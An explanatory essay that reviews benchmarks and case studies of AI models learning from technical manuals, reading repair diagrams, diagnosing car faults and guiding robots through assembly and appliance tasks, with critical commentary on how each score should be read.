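Newer models are not always better at this, so it would be risky to assume that a later model has improved without testing it. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5.1 but scored 5.6 points lower in the February tests. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long documents and broke rules the documents stated explicitly.

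The May ranking predates the models of autumn 2026. Some of these appear in HANDBOOK.md, a related benchmark from the data company Surge AI, which tests whether a model can follow long company policy documents while using workplace software. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon has 36.6%. These scores are not comparable with CL-bench's, because following a policy is different from learning an unfamiliar subject, but they suggest that the newest models still often fail to apply a long document correctly.

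### Letting the model study first

In the original tests, most models did better when they reasoned more before answering. GPT-5.1 gained 2.5 points and Kimi K2 gained 5.7. Another approach is to have the model study the document before it sees any of the real tasks.

*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Ctx2Skill, a system that helps a model learn from an unfamiliar document through self-play, with copies of the model working against each other. One copy, the Challenger, reads the document and writes five practice tasks with grading criteria. Another, the Reasoner, tries to solve them, and a judge grades its answers. If the Reasoner fails, other copies work out what it missed and add this to a file of notes, called skills. If it succeeds easily, they add advice to a separate file that helps the Challenger write harder tasks. The system never changes the model's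 weights. After five rounds, it puts the Reasoner's notes at the start of the model's input for the real tasks.

The Challenger's tasks could become so extreme that the notes cover odd cases at the expense of the basics. With an older model, GPT-4.1, the score fell from 15.9% with the first round's notes to 14.7% with the fifth's. Si and colleagues therefore keep up to two tasks from each round, the worst failure and the easiest success. They test every version of the notes on all these tasks and choose the version that does best on both kinds. This raised the score to 16.5%.

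| Model | Without notes | Notes from a single reading | Notes from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

Self-play raised GPT-5.1's score on procedural tasks from 22.8% to 26.9%, while notes from a single reading slightly lowered it. Practice therefore seems to help in a way that summarising the document does not, much as a student may learn more from trying problems than from copying out a chapter.

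GPT-5.1 starts from 21.1% here because Si and colleagues ran it with its default reasoning effort. It scored 23.7% at high effort, and 25.8% is only about two points better than that. GPT-5.1 also judged both the practice answers and the final ones, so some of the notes may have helped the Reasoner score well with this particular judge. The system had up to 25 practice tasks on each document, and up to 50 further attempts when it chose between versions of the notes. People compared with it should have time to practise too.

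Smaller models can also improve. Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*, a page that collects published results, lists the model Qwen3.5-9B at 10.43% on its own and at 15.8% in May 2026 with a method called ContextGuard.

Dou and colleagues go further and propose changing the training itself, by pairing unfamiliar documents with tasks that depend on them. They hope this would make models attend more closely to the text they are given. It might well produce a more useful assistant, but it would also make the score harder to interpret, for the same reason that training on 100,000 invented machines would.

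### Learning from messy material

Mechanics also learn from sources much less orderly than a manual. Xerox's technicians told each other stories about difficult repairs, and an amateur with a misfiring engine may read a long forum thread in which much of the advice is wrong.

CL-bench Life, a companion benchmark from the same team, covers this kind of material. It has 405 tasks and 5,348 criteria, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The contexts include group chats, meeting transcripts, personal notes, document edit histories, and records such as game logs and fitness data. To solve a task, the model has to combine information that several people may have written at different times and for other purposes. Scoring is again all-or-nothing, but Tencent Hunyuan sets the judge to a higher reasoning effort than for the original benchmark.

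A system that did well on CL-bench and badly on CL-bench Life could be a good choice for a garage with up-to-date official manuals. It would help less with old machines like those Crawford worked on, whose weaknesses mechanics knew mostly by word of mouth. Both benchmarks contain only text, so neither covers the diagrams that a repair manual depends on.

### Does using a manual once count as learning?

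Dou and colleagues argue that it does, because the knowledge is new and the model contributes the reasoning needed to apply it. They see the scores as a sign of an early ability to learn on the spot, since a model can't work out the laws of a fictional country without reading them. Burnell and colleagues' definition would also include it.

One objection is that the model only consults the manual, like a student in an open-book exam, and is no more capable than before once the manual is removed. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs as a way to hide a model's inability to store memories.

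But a handy adult who replaces a gasket with the bulletin open is also consulting it, and in Anderson's theory this is how people begin to acquire a skill. Unlike the system, the person usually remembers something for the next engine. This difference matters a great deal if a garage plans to train the system like an apprentice, but very little if it can supply the manual every time.

Ctx2Skill falls somewhere in between. Its notes stay useful for any later task on the same document, and they can also help a different model. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1% with notes written by GPT-5.1, almost as much as with its own notes. Burnell and colleagues could count these notes as something the system has learned, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call them another workaround.

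Reliability is a separate problem, because a model that solves a quarter of its tasks has not acquired a skill, wherever its knowledge is stored. CL-bench also doesn't measure whether a model gets better with practice. About half of its tasks come in sequences, but the later ones build on standard solutions to the earlier ones, and the score is the number of tasks solved. A tester could measure improvement by giving the model ten comparable problems on one manual, in a different order each run. The manual would stay in the input throughout, and the tester would tell the model after each problem what it got wrong. If the model solved more of the last five problems than the first five, it would be learning from practice as well as from the manual.

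## Testing whether a model can read repair diagrams and find a fault

Much of the information in a repair manual is in drawings, which CL-bench leaves out. To repair an engine from a manual, a model has to connect those drawings with the text around them. It also has to work out which part has failed, which the manual's writers could not know in advance.

### Why repair drawings are hard to read

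An exploded view is a drawing of an assembly with its parts pulled apart, each shown near the place where it fits. A thin line connects each part to a number, known as a callout. A table, often on another page, gives the name, part number and quantity for each callout. A mechanic needs the drawing to see where the part labeled 14 goes and the table to find out what it is.

*Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,056 technical drawings from US military manuals, most of this kind. Half show at least 17 parts, and about a quarter show more than 30. The table for one drawing can run to five pages, and some assemblies need several drawings that share a table. The tables also list parts by their stockroom names, such as "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE" for a self-locking nut.

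Written procedures add references of their own, as Honda's bulletin does when it sends the technician to another document.

### Naming parts in military manuals

Kumar and colleagues used their drawings to test four vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. The drawings come from ten manuals totaling 6,940 pages. Six cover trucks such as the Humvee, three cover aircraft engines, and one covers a crane on a barge. All ten are lists of repair parts and special tools, so the benchmark tests whether a model can find and name parts, not whether it can follow a repair procedure.

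In the first task, the model sees one of 494 drawings without its table. It has to list every numbered part with a description, part number and quantity, but only the description is scored. The answer key comes from the manuals' tables, which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcribed. Human checkers found 819 of 830 sampled items correct.

For the second task, an expert wrote 60 questions about 12 drawings. This time the image includes the tables. Some questions are about facts, such as the part number of item 14, and others are about what a mechanic would need to know, such as which hardware to replace during assembly. Another model grades each answer from 1 to 5.

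These are the results when Kumar and colleagues told the models to work step by step. The first three scores are out of 1.

| System | Item numbers listed | Wording of descriptions | Meaning of descriptions | Answers to questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.865 | 0.179 | 0.360 | 3.20 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.858 | 0.090 | 0.273 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 0.817 | 0.127 | 0.296 | 3.00 |
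| Gemma 4 26B | 0.813 | 0.058 | 0.231 | 2.60 |
| Text-recognition program | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.002 | not tested |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably locate the parts, but the high scores for item numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A model gets credit for each number that appears in both its list and the table, even if it gives the part the wrong name, and extra numbers aren't penalized. If the callouts run upwards from 1, as they usually do in parts lists, a model could list the numbers 1 to 30 without looking at the drawings and score perfectly on most of them. The text-recognition program's near-zero score doesn't rule this out, because the program searched for printed text instead of listing numbers in order.

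The wording scores are probably too harsh. They measure how many words a model's description shares with the table's, and the published definition separates words only at spaces. "Nut" therefore doesn't match "NUT," with its comma, and "self-locking nut" would get no credit for the nut above. The models do two to six times better on the meaning score, which compares what the two phrases mean, but Claude's score still works out at only about 0.42 for each part it listed. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to harmless paraphrase, but they don't report how many of the descriptions a mechanic would accept.

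The 60 questions are a better guide to how well a model could use a manual, since a mechanic would have the tables too. All four models averaged around 3, the grade for an answer with some key points right and others missing or wrong. They often found the relevant area of the drawing but missed a quantity or misread a part's designation. With so few questions, the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. The grading is also rough, because the judges agreed only moderately with an expert who scored 15 of the answers.

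Some of the typical errors would matter more in a workshop than others. Models sometimes stopped after listing 10 to 15 of more than 30 parts, which a mechanic would notice at once. They also matched the right name to the wrong number where the lines on a drawing crowded together, and wrote a quantity of 1 when they couldn't read the real one. A mechanic who trusted these answers might order the wrong part or too few bolts. Other failures were in the format of the answer. GPT-5.2 often failed to produce a usable list without the step-by-step instructions, which is largely why its score for item numbers rose from 0.608 to 0.817 with them.

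Wiring diagrams were the hardest type. The models listed 62% of the items on them, compared with 84% on exploded views, perhaps because wiring diagrams use labels and connector codes instead of simple callouts. There were only 26 wiring diagrams, but the result matters for diagnosing the misfire, since a technician who has ruled out the coil and spark plug may have to trace the wiring next.

Kumar and colleagues did not test any people, and naming a part from its outline alone may be hard for a handy adult too. The manuals are free to download, so the models may have seen the tables in training, although the poor descriptions suggest this didn't help much.

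A mechanic must also match the drawing to a real engine and read real instruments. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on computer-generated photographs of solar installation and vehicle repair. The best models could read labels and number plates but were weak at reading measurements and judging small parts. In one task, models judged 75% of upright tape measures to be leaning. The vehicle scenes show bodywork, number plates and paperwork, not engines, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model could read a leak-down gauge from a photograph.

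### Diagnosis as a choice of tests

Finding a fault usually takes several tests, and a good mechanic chooses each one for what its result could rule out. Many factory manuals set out the order in a flow chart. Silicon Chip (1994) reproduces one for a Subaru Liberty engine that won't start. If a fuel injector isn't working, the mechanic checks the voltage reaching it, then the injector itself, then the voltage and connectors at the engine computer, with replacing the computer as the last step.

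A chart gives the same order of tests for every car, but a technician can also consider which faults are likely in a particular car. Suppose the misfire stayed on cylinder 3 after the technician moved the coil and plug, and the compression is low. From experience with similar engines, the technician estimates a 40% chance of a leaking valve, 30% of a leaking head gasket and 30% of worn piston rings. The technician also knows roughly how often each fault produces each result in a leak-down test. The numbers in this example are invented.

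| Main sign in the leak-down test | If the gasket leaks | If a valve leaks | If the rings leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles in the coolant | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Hiss at the tailpipe or intake | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Hiss from the crankcase | 10% | 10% | 85% |
| No clear sign | 15% | 8% | 8% |

If the coolant bubbles, the technician multiplies the starting chance of each fault by the chance that it would cause bubbles:

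Gasket: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.210

Valve: 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008

Rings: 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006

These add up to 0.224, and the gasket's share is 0.210 ÷ 0.224, or about 94%. The same calculation for the other signs gives:

| Main sign | Chance of seeing it | Gasket | Valve | Rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles in the coolant | 22% | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| Hiss at the tailpipe or intake | 35% | 4% | 91% | 4% |
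| Hiss from the crankcase | 33% | 9% | 12% | 78% |
| No clear sign | 10% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

In this example, the test is more likely to miss a leaking gasket than any other fault, so an unclear result makes a leaking gasket more likely than before. A technician who took that result as evidence that the gasket was fine would be mistaken.

The technician can use the same numbers to decide whether to do the leak-down test. Without it, the best guess is the valve, which is right 40% of the time. With it, the most likely fault is the right one 83% of the time. The technician could instead pressurise the cooling system and see whether it holds. If it loses pressure in 80% of cases with a bad gasket and 5% of cases without one, this test raises the figure to only 62%, because it can't tell valve faults from ring faults. It might still be the sensible place to start if it takes five minutes and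 the leak-down test takes an hour. Repeating the compression test would add almost nothing, because all three faults lower the reading.

The amount of extra work a wrong guess causes also matters. A mechanic who removes the head to replace the gasket can inspect the valves at the same time, because they sit in the head. Reaching worn rings takes more disassembly, because they are on the pistons, further inside the engine.

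To test how well a model diagnoses faults, a tester has to withhold the result of each engine test until the model asks for it, which a written certification exam doesn't do. In a simulator, each engine could have a hidden fault, and each test could take a set number of hours. The score could include the hours spent and the working parts replaced, as well as whether the final diagnosis was right.

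### Advice on phones and computers

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 991 repair questions from Reddit. Of these, 350 were about recovering data, 335 about phones, 306 about computers and none about cars. The models had no manual, so the study measured what they already knew rather than what they could learn.

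Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote reference answers, and other technicians checked them. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller relative of one of the tested models, then graded the models' answers for correctness, completeness, practicality and safety.

GPT-5.4 did best overall, with 0.84 out of 1 on data recovery in English. It did less well on phones, where its English answers averaged about 3.3 out of 5 for correctness and 4.4 for completeness. The judge saw the technician's answer only when grading correctness. This may explain part of the gap between the two scores, because an answer can look complete to someone who doesn't know what an expert would say, and the owner of a broken phone or car usually doesn't.

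Many of the errors were specific to the hardware. On phones, GPT-5.4 often overlooked ways to test and repair damaged circuit boards, and on computers it confused different kinds of failure. Questions about Apple's Face ID were especially hard, and Rahman and colleagues suggest this is partly because Apple controls the necessary tools and documentation. Access to the right manual might correct some of these errors.

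GPT-5.4 also put steps in the wrong order. It sometimes recommended disk-repair software before copying the failing drive, which could destroy the data the owner wanted to save. On computer problems, it tended to give long checklists without identifying the most useful next step. Choosing that step is the skill in the leak-down example, and it requires more than knowing every test on the list.

The models' advice was least safe for phones, whose batteries can catch fire. The judge considered the advice from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 safe less than a quarter of the time each. The instructions may have contributed, because they asked for one concise paragraph that was "direct, technical, and practical" and didn't mention safety. A model that left out a warning to save space would have lost the point for safety.

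GPT-5.4's lead is somewhat uncertain because its judge came from the same company, and Rahman and colleagues did not have people grade the answers as well. *Enginuity* avoided this problem by never letting a model grade its own answers. The Rahman study also stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a model would change its answer after an unexpected test result.

### The Jeep that failed its emissions test

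A case from November 2026 includes that back-and-forth. Muhammad Zulali's 1994 Jeep Cherokee had failed California's emissions test because it produced too much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that increases when fuel burns hotter. In a video, he described how two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, helped him get it to pass. Tom's Hardware's *1994 Jeep Cherokee owner hacks 32-year-old car with Claude AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I just did the wiring and the driving." He credited Claude with most of the diagnosis and Codex with nearly all the work on the computer's memory.

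The Jeep is too old to have a standard diagnostic socket. Claude explained how the car's engine computer communicates, and Zulali wired an Arduino Nano, a $3 circuit board, between the diagnostic plug and his laptop. The parts cost about $15. Claude could then read live data and fault codes, and could use a test function built into the engine computer to run the fuel pump.

According to ClubAlfa's *Jeep Cherokee del ‘94 supera il test emissioni*, Claude guided Zulali through road tests, a search for exhaust leaks, fuel-pressure measurements and unplugging the injectors one at a time. An early reading suggested that the computer was adding 22% extra fuel, which didn't fit the high nitrogen oxide emissions. ClubAlfa's *1994 Jeep Cherokee fails inspection, but AI helps solve the problem* traces the 22% figure to an error in how the diagnostic software interpreted the Jeep's data. After the calculation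 was corrected, logs from the road showed that the computer was slightly reducing the fuel.

Claude then copied the computer's entire 32-kilobyte program in about 18 minutes and found a fuel table specific to California. Gemelli explains in *La Jeep del 1994 riparata con l'intelligenza artificiale* that this table cuts the fuel at the engine load used in the emissions test. The obvious remedy was to install the version for other states, but a technician could not reprogram this Jeep's computer because Chrysler had built the car about four months before it introduced computers that allowed this. Codex found a way to send a small program over the same wires and change values in a memory chip that keeps its contents without power.

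TechRadar's *Claude just reverse-engineered a 1994 Jeep Cherokee* reports that the Jeep passed about a week after Claude started work. Zulali did more by hand than his summary suggests. Besides wiring and driving, he adjusted the fuel mixture himself before the AI work began, which made the test results worse. He also did the checks under the bonnet and took the car to be tested. TechRadar calls him a developer, so he may have been better prepared than most car owners to work with coding tools, though ClubAlfa reports that he claims to know little about mechanics or electronics.

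The models also had earlier work to build on. Hackaday's *Reading Jeep ECUs With AI And Arduino* (2026) reports that the project drew on code that others had extracted from similar engine computers and on laszlodaniel's *ChryslerScanner*, hardware and software for communicating with older Chryslers. Gemelli blames ChryslerScanner for the misleading fuel figure, so the models also had to find a mistake in the work they were building on.

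### What one Jeep can show

If the account is accurate, these models can work with a willing helper to diagnose and change a system that the owner had no dealer tool for. A written benchmark couldn't establish that. But a single success doesn't show how often the method works, and people whose cars still failed are less likely to make a video about it. Zulali also checked his published software on only this one Jeep.

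The models also may not have found the real fault. The California table was in the computer when the Jeep was new, and the car presumably met the state's limits then, so something else may have changed in the 32 years since. Gemelli reports a fuel pressure of 10 pounds per square inch, which Zulali called "terrible", and low pressure could leave the engine short of fuel. Adding fuel through the software might have compensated for a worn part without repairing it. A fairer trial would have restored the pressure, retested the emissions, and only then changed the table, with several runs at each stage to allow for ordinary variation.

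The press accounts disagree about the first connection. Tom's Hardware and ClubAlfa say it worked immediately, whereas Gemelli says it took several attempts and didn't work until 1:30 in the morning. Landes's *A 32-Year-Old Jeep ECU, $15 in Parts, and Two AI Agents* notes that the published coverage includes no complete official test documents. It also warns that changing the fuel settings can affect emissions outside the test conditions.

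Zulali's next project relied more directly on a manual. Al Bayan's *شغّل المحرك وافتح النوافذ* reports that he had AI tools analyse the Jeep's 348-page wiring manual to identify the circuits he needed. He then connected 44 wires so that ChatGPT could start the engine and operate the windows and lights by voice. This is encouraging, since wiring diagrams were the hardest type in *Enginuity*, but counting the wires that the models identified wrongly at first would better measure how well they read the manual.

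### A mechanic tries ChatGPT

A trial by a professional mechanic went less well. *Can AI Accurately Diagnose Car Problems?* (Schmid, 2026) describes how the YouTube channel Royalty Auto Service asked ChatGPT about a 2016 Honda Civic that buzzed but wouldn't start. ChatGPT first suggested checking a starter relay that is hard to reach. The mechanic checked the ignition switch first because it was easier. ChatGPT eventually concluded that the car needed a new switch, but it never suggested measuring the voltage on the wire that feeds the switch. If that wire had no power, perhaps because of a blown fuse, a new switch would have wasted money.

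Both mistakes concern the choice of test. It may have been reasonable to suspect the relay, but a mechanic would also consider how hard it is to reach, as Crawford did with the stripped screws on old Hondas. The missing voltage check would have distinguished between two faults that look the same to the driver. The mechanic noticed both mistakes because he already knew the job, but a car owner without that knowledge might have followed the advice and bought the switch.

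The two cases differ in too many ways to show which AI system is better at diagnosis. In the Jeep, the models could take their own readings, revise their conclusions over several days and inspect the program that controlled the fuel. In the Civic, ChatGPT depended on what the mechanic told it. The cylinder 3 misfire would be closer to the Civic case, because the engine computer can report the misfire but someone still has to connect the air line, listen at the tailpipe and look for bubbles in the coolant.

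## Testing whether a robot can carry out the manual's instructions

In the Jeep repair, the AI systems relied on the owner to do the wiring, the driving and the checks under the bonnet. A robot working from a manual has to turn the instructions into movements itself. Researchers have mostly tested this on furniture, household appliances and LEGO models, where the parts are light and mistakes do little damage. Designers give the robots in these tests a lot of help, so it is important to separate what each robot got from the manual from what its designers supplied.

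### From a furniture manual to moving arms

The usual method divides the work among several programs. *Manual2Skill* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this method to assemble IKEA furniture, whose manuals are almost entirely pictures.

OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4o receives the manual and a photograph of the loose parts, which other software has numbered. It names every part and its role, such as the seat of a chair, and then lists which parts each step joins. The system turns this list into an assembly graph, a tree diagram with single parts at the tips of the branches and the finished chair at the root. Each junction is a group of parts the robot has to join. The graph also marks interchangeable parts, such as four identical legs, so the robot can use them in any order.

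A second model works out where each part goes and which way it faces by comparing the manual's drawing of the step with 3D scans of the parts. Tie and colleagues trained it on computer-generated drawings of chairs, tables and lamps, with 12,000 examples of each. It put 87% of chair parts in the right place with the drawing and 14% without it, so it was clearly using the drawing. It was much less accurate for lamps (24%) and tables (18%).

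A planning program then searches for a path that brings each part to its place without hitting anything. The robot grips the parts according to rules the researchers wrote, holding a stick by its middle and a flat board by its edge.

In simulation, the system assembled 29 of 50 IKEA items, compared with 15 for a simpler method that worked from a picture of the finished item. All the items had six parts or fewer, and the simulation left out the robot, so the parts moved through the air by themselves. Most failures came from a mistake in the assembly graph. GPT-4o got about 68% of the joining steps right for these small items but only about 13% for items with seven or more parts. Both percentages come from the best of several runs.

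Tie and colleagues then used two real robot arms on four IKEA items, with ten attempts at each. They also repeated the experiment but supplied the correct positions, to see how many failures came from the second model.

| Item | Average share of steps completed | With correct positions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Flisat stool | 60% | 72.5% |
| Sundvik chair | 68% | 80% |
| Variera shelf | 80% | 85% |
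| Knagglig box | 85% | 90% |

A robot that completed four steps out of five in every attempt would score 80% here without ever finishing a piece of furniture. Supplying the correct positions removed only about a third of the shortfall. The main remaining problems were awkward grips, the planner's failure to find a path, and paths that ended in collisions.

People also did some of the hardest work. They cropped the manual's pages to show only the relevant parts, because nails and human figures distracted GPT-4o. Without cropping, its score for the joining steps fell from 68% to 43%. People scanned each part with a phone app, and they pushed parts in by hand whenever one had to fit into another. The system ignored screws. It used the manual to work out which parts to join and how they fit together, but its designers supplied nearly all the physical skill. GPT-4o may also have learned in training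 what a common IKEA chair looks like, and the researchers did not test its planning without the manual.

The planning stage worked on a few other objects. GPT-4o produced a correct graph in all five attempts for a toy car axle, a model aircraft and a robotic arm. But the researchers drew the manuals for the axle and the aircraft themselves, with one step per page, and no robot carried out the plans.

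### Learning what the buttons do

A system can take more from the manual when the physical work is simple. In *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ApBot, which operates control panels by pressing buttons and turning dials.

ApBot uses GPT-4o to turn the manual into a short program that lists the appliance's settings, its buttons and how each button changes the settings. Image-recognition software then finds the buttons in a photograph, and GPT-4o matches them to the buttons listed in the program. Ordinary code works out how many presses a task needs. For example, raising a setting from 1 to 5 takes four presses of "+".

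Manuals can be vague and GPT-4o makes mistakes, so ApBot checks the setting after each group of actions. Suppose its program predicts that one press will change a fan from low to high, but the fan goes to medium. ApBot keeps pressing the button, and the fan goes to high, low and then medium again. ApBot uses this full cycle to correct its program, then presses once more to reach high. This is a small case of learning by practice, even though GPT-4o's weights never change.

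Zhang and colleagues tested ApBot on 30 simulated appliances, with 50 tasks for each type. The last column gives the results when GPT-4o chose each action directly from the manual and a picture of the panel.

| Appliance | Settings per task | ApBot | ApBot without corrections | GPT-4o acting directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumidifier | 1 | 98% | 84% | 80% |
| Bottle washer | 2 | 100% | 74% | 46% |
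| Rice cooker | 3 | 96% | 26% | 40% |
| Microwave oven | 4 | 86% | 32% | 22% |
| Bread maker | 5 | 88% | 0% | 22% |
| Washing machine | 6 | 90% | 0% | 32% |

Without corrections, ApBot failed all 100 tasks on bread makers and washing machines. Its first version of the program for these appliances must almost always have contained a mistake, which it had to find by trying the buttons in order to succeed. It would have scored very poorly on a test that stopped after the reading stage.

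The simulator made the corrections easier by reporting each new setting in words. With a real robot arm, ApBot had to judge the result from a photograph. It succeeded in 90% of attempts across a blender, an induction cooker and a water dispenser, compared with 83% for the direct method. The test covered only nine different tasks, and ApBot did worse than the direct method on the water dispenser, succeeding in 70% of attempts compared with 100%.

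ApBot learned from the manual which settings an appliance has and how to change them. Its designers supplied the structure of the program, the error checks, the button-pressing routine and the strategy of trying every setting. They also picked out the relevant parts of the manuals for the simulated appliances. ApBot doesn't open doors or put anything inside an appliance, so it could set a washing machine's program but not load the clothes.

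Trying every setting works on a fan because the fan returns to its starting setting, but a mechanic who turns a cylinder head bolt until it snaps can't go back to the correct angle.

### Two benchmarks for appliances

In *CheckManual*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used something close to the invented engine described earlier. They had GPT-4o invent a function for each button, knob and lever on 3D models of household appliances. They then generated matching manuals, and people corrected the mistakes. Two microwaves with identical controls could therefore work differently, so a robot couldn't rely on its general knowledge of microwaves. The benchmark has 1,107 manuals for 369 appliances and 1,464 tasks of up to 18 steps.

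Its three levels add the physical work gradually. At the first, the system only has to write a plan, and it has a 3D model with each part already located in the camera image. At the second, it also has to carry out the plan with a simulated gripper and use the 3D model to locate the parts itself. At the third, it has only the manual and the camera.

The baseline system, which Long and colleagues built around GPT-4o, produced a correct plan for 20.7% of tasks at the first level. It completed 2.4% of tasks at the second level and 2.9% at the third. The second and third levels used different software to control the gripper, so the difference in their scores doesn't show whether the 3D model helped.

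They also ran the system without the manual. At the third level, its success rate fell from 2.9% (42 tasks) to 0.55% (8 tasks). The system did about five times better with the manual, but it still failed at almost all the tasks. The engine test needs the same comparison, and a tester should report the success rates as well as the ratio, because the ratio alone would be very misleading.

*RealAppliance*, a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, uses real manuals. Gao, Long and colleagues (2025) objected that the text and pictures in CheckManual's manuals differ too much from real ones, and that ApBot's simulator revealed the result of each action. They built detailed simulations of 100 real appliances, including their springs, lights, screens and safety locks. The benchmark has 979 tasks, which average about 7.6 steps each.

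Gao and colleagues test five things: finding the right pages of the manual, planning the whole job in advance, locating a part in an image, adjusting the plan after something unexpected happens (such as someone opening a door that the robot had closed), and doing all of these in sequence. Several leading models did fairly well at finding pages. Their precision (the share of chosen pages that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant pages that they chose) were between 78% and 90%.

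Planning in advance was much harder. The open model GLM-4.5V did best, getting 2.7% of its plans completely right, while GPT-5 scored 1.2%. ApBot scored 2.1%, though it had averaged 93% on its own simulated appliances.

Several differences help explain ApBot's drop in performance. The new tasks include opening doors and moving objects, which its developers had left out. It also had to plan the whole job before acting, so it couldn't use the corrections that had helped it succeed with the bread makers. A plan counted as correct only if every step named the right action with exactly the right details, and errors compound over seven or eight steps.

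Compounding can't fully explain the low scores, though. On average, GLM-4.5V completed only 3.7% of a task's steps, barely above its success rate, so its failed plans earned almost no credit. Either the models usually went wrong at the start, or the scoring rejected many steps that would have worked on the appliance. Having people write plans for the same tasks would help show which.

### Building LEGO models from pictures

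*JARVIS* (October 2026) tests whether current AI models can control a robot through a whole assembly job. It has 236,679 tasks based on 8,987 LEGO scenes, and the published results come from 50 of those tasks. In each task, a simulated arm must add 1 to 29 bricks to a partly built model. The manual has pictures but no words.

The AI model is given the manual and a camera view from above, and it writes a short program to move the robot arm. The program calls on skills the designers have supplied for gripping, moving and placing bricks, so the model works out what to build without directly controlling the arm's joints. After the program runs, the model gets a new image and a report of what happened, and it can try again.

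The score runs from 0 to 100. It combines how accurately the arm placed each brick with the share of bricks it put within 5 centimetres of their targets, and slow work lowers it. The studs on a LEGO brick are only 8 millimetres apart, so a brick could count as placed without being attached to anything. A score of 17 therefore doesn't mean that the robot finished 17% of the models.

Nine AI models took the test, most of them released in 2025. DeepSeek-V4.1 came first with 17.39, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 17.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.04. These differences are too small to show which is best. The skills that the designers built for the task had a much larger effect. The average score was 7.88 when the models had only general commands for moving the arm and 14.71 when they had these skills, so the skills accounted for nearly half of the higher score.

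Scores fell sharply as the models had to place more bricks, especially when the model was already large. These are averages for the three leading systems:

| Bricks already in place | 1–2 bricks to add | 3–5 bricks to add | 6 or more to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 40.0 | 18.3 | no tasks |
| 30 to 78 | 30.1 | 17.3 | 10.7 |
| 79 or more | 16.6 | 13.1 | 4.4 |

Much of the trouble was in planning, which better robot hands would not have fixed. In a separate planning test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the most steps from the manual, but only 65 of 259.

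The models were also bad at correcting their mistakes. In 25 tasks that the researchers had deliberately disturbed, attempts at recovery raised the average score only from 54.73 to 55.14. In the main test, the three leading models scored lower when prompted to reflect on a failed attempt and try again than when they weren't. Written lessons from earlier tasks were more useful, but they raised first-round scores by only 0.6 to 1.5 points over the scores without reflection. ApBot corrected itself much more successfully, probably because a control panel setting has few possible values, while a badly placed brick can be anywhere.

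*JARVIS* doesn't measure how much a robot gains from a manual the way CheckManual does. A robot without the pictures wouldn't know what to build, so its score wouldn't be a meaningful comparison.

### General control models, practice and single-purpose machines

Other researchers train a single model, called a vision-language-action model, to turn camera images and a spoken or written command directly into robot movements. Such a model could in principle replace the separate programs for planning, gripping and moving, and some developers hope it will eventually handle tasks it wasn't trained on.

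The teams behind the manual-reading systems had several reasons for not relying on a vision-language-action model. Tie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these models need vast amounts of training data and struggle with long or complicated jobs. Long and colleagues added that existing models couldn't read a manual of many pages. In October 2026, *JARVIS* still described new robots and tasks as often requiring demonstrations and further training. These teams were promoting alternatives and did not run such a model on their own tests, so their judgement is not an independent measurement.

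Gao and colleagues tested RoboBrain 2.0, a model that plans robot tasks and, its developers claim, can generalise to new ones. Neither version they tried produced a completely correct plan. RoboBrain doesn't control the robot's movements, so the result doesn't show how well a control model would handle an unfamiliar object. But it does suggest caution about claims of generality that rest on a developer's own tests.

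A robot that needs demonstrations can still acquire a skill, much as an apprentice learns by watching a mechanic. But the tester would have to count the demonstrations as part of the robot's experience. If engineers guided its arm through fifty gasket replacements and then gave it Honda's bulletin, success on the next engine would be weak evidence that it had learned from the bulletin.

Robots can also learn from their own attempts. In NVIDIA's ENPIRE project, AI agents try to improve a robot's skills through repeated trials on physical equipment. *JARVIS* cites it as work on improving control through practice, which is a separate question from whether a model can follow a manual. A system that combined the two could learn what to do from the manual and how each step should feel from practice, though practicing on engines would be slow and expensive.

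SmartBay, a machine built to change tires, represents the opposite approach. Its engineers know the job in advance and can design the equipment, sensors and sequence of movements around it. Even if the company's claims about its performance are accurate, they are not evidence that the machine could learn to replace a gasket.

### What an engine adds

None of the robots in these tests worked on an engine. The closest example is a toy car axle, for which Manual2Skill produced only a plan. Engine repair would add several difficulties that mostly don't arise with furniture, control panels and bricks.

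| Difficulty | Example from the engine job | What the robots did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled force | Tightening head bolts to a set torque and then a set angle | ApBot's arm pressed 1 millimetre past the surface of a button |
| Tight spaces | Fitting a hand and a wrench into a crowded engine bay | The arms worked on parts laid out in the open |
| Hidden fasteners | Finding a bolt by touch behind another component | JARVIS's camera looked down on the bricks |
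| Corroded parts | Freeing a seized bolt without snapping it | The parts were new or simulated |
| Costly mistakes | Gouging the sealing surface of the head | ApBot could cycle through a setting until it was right |

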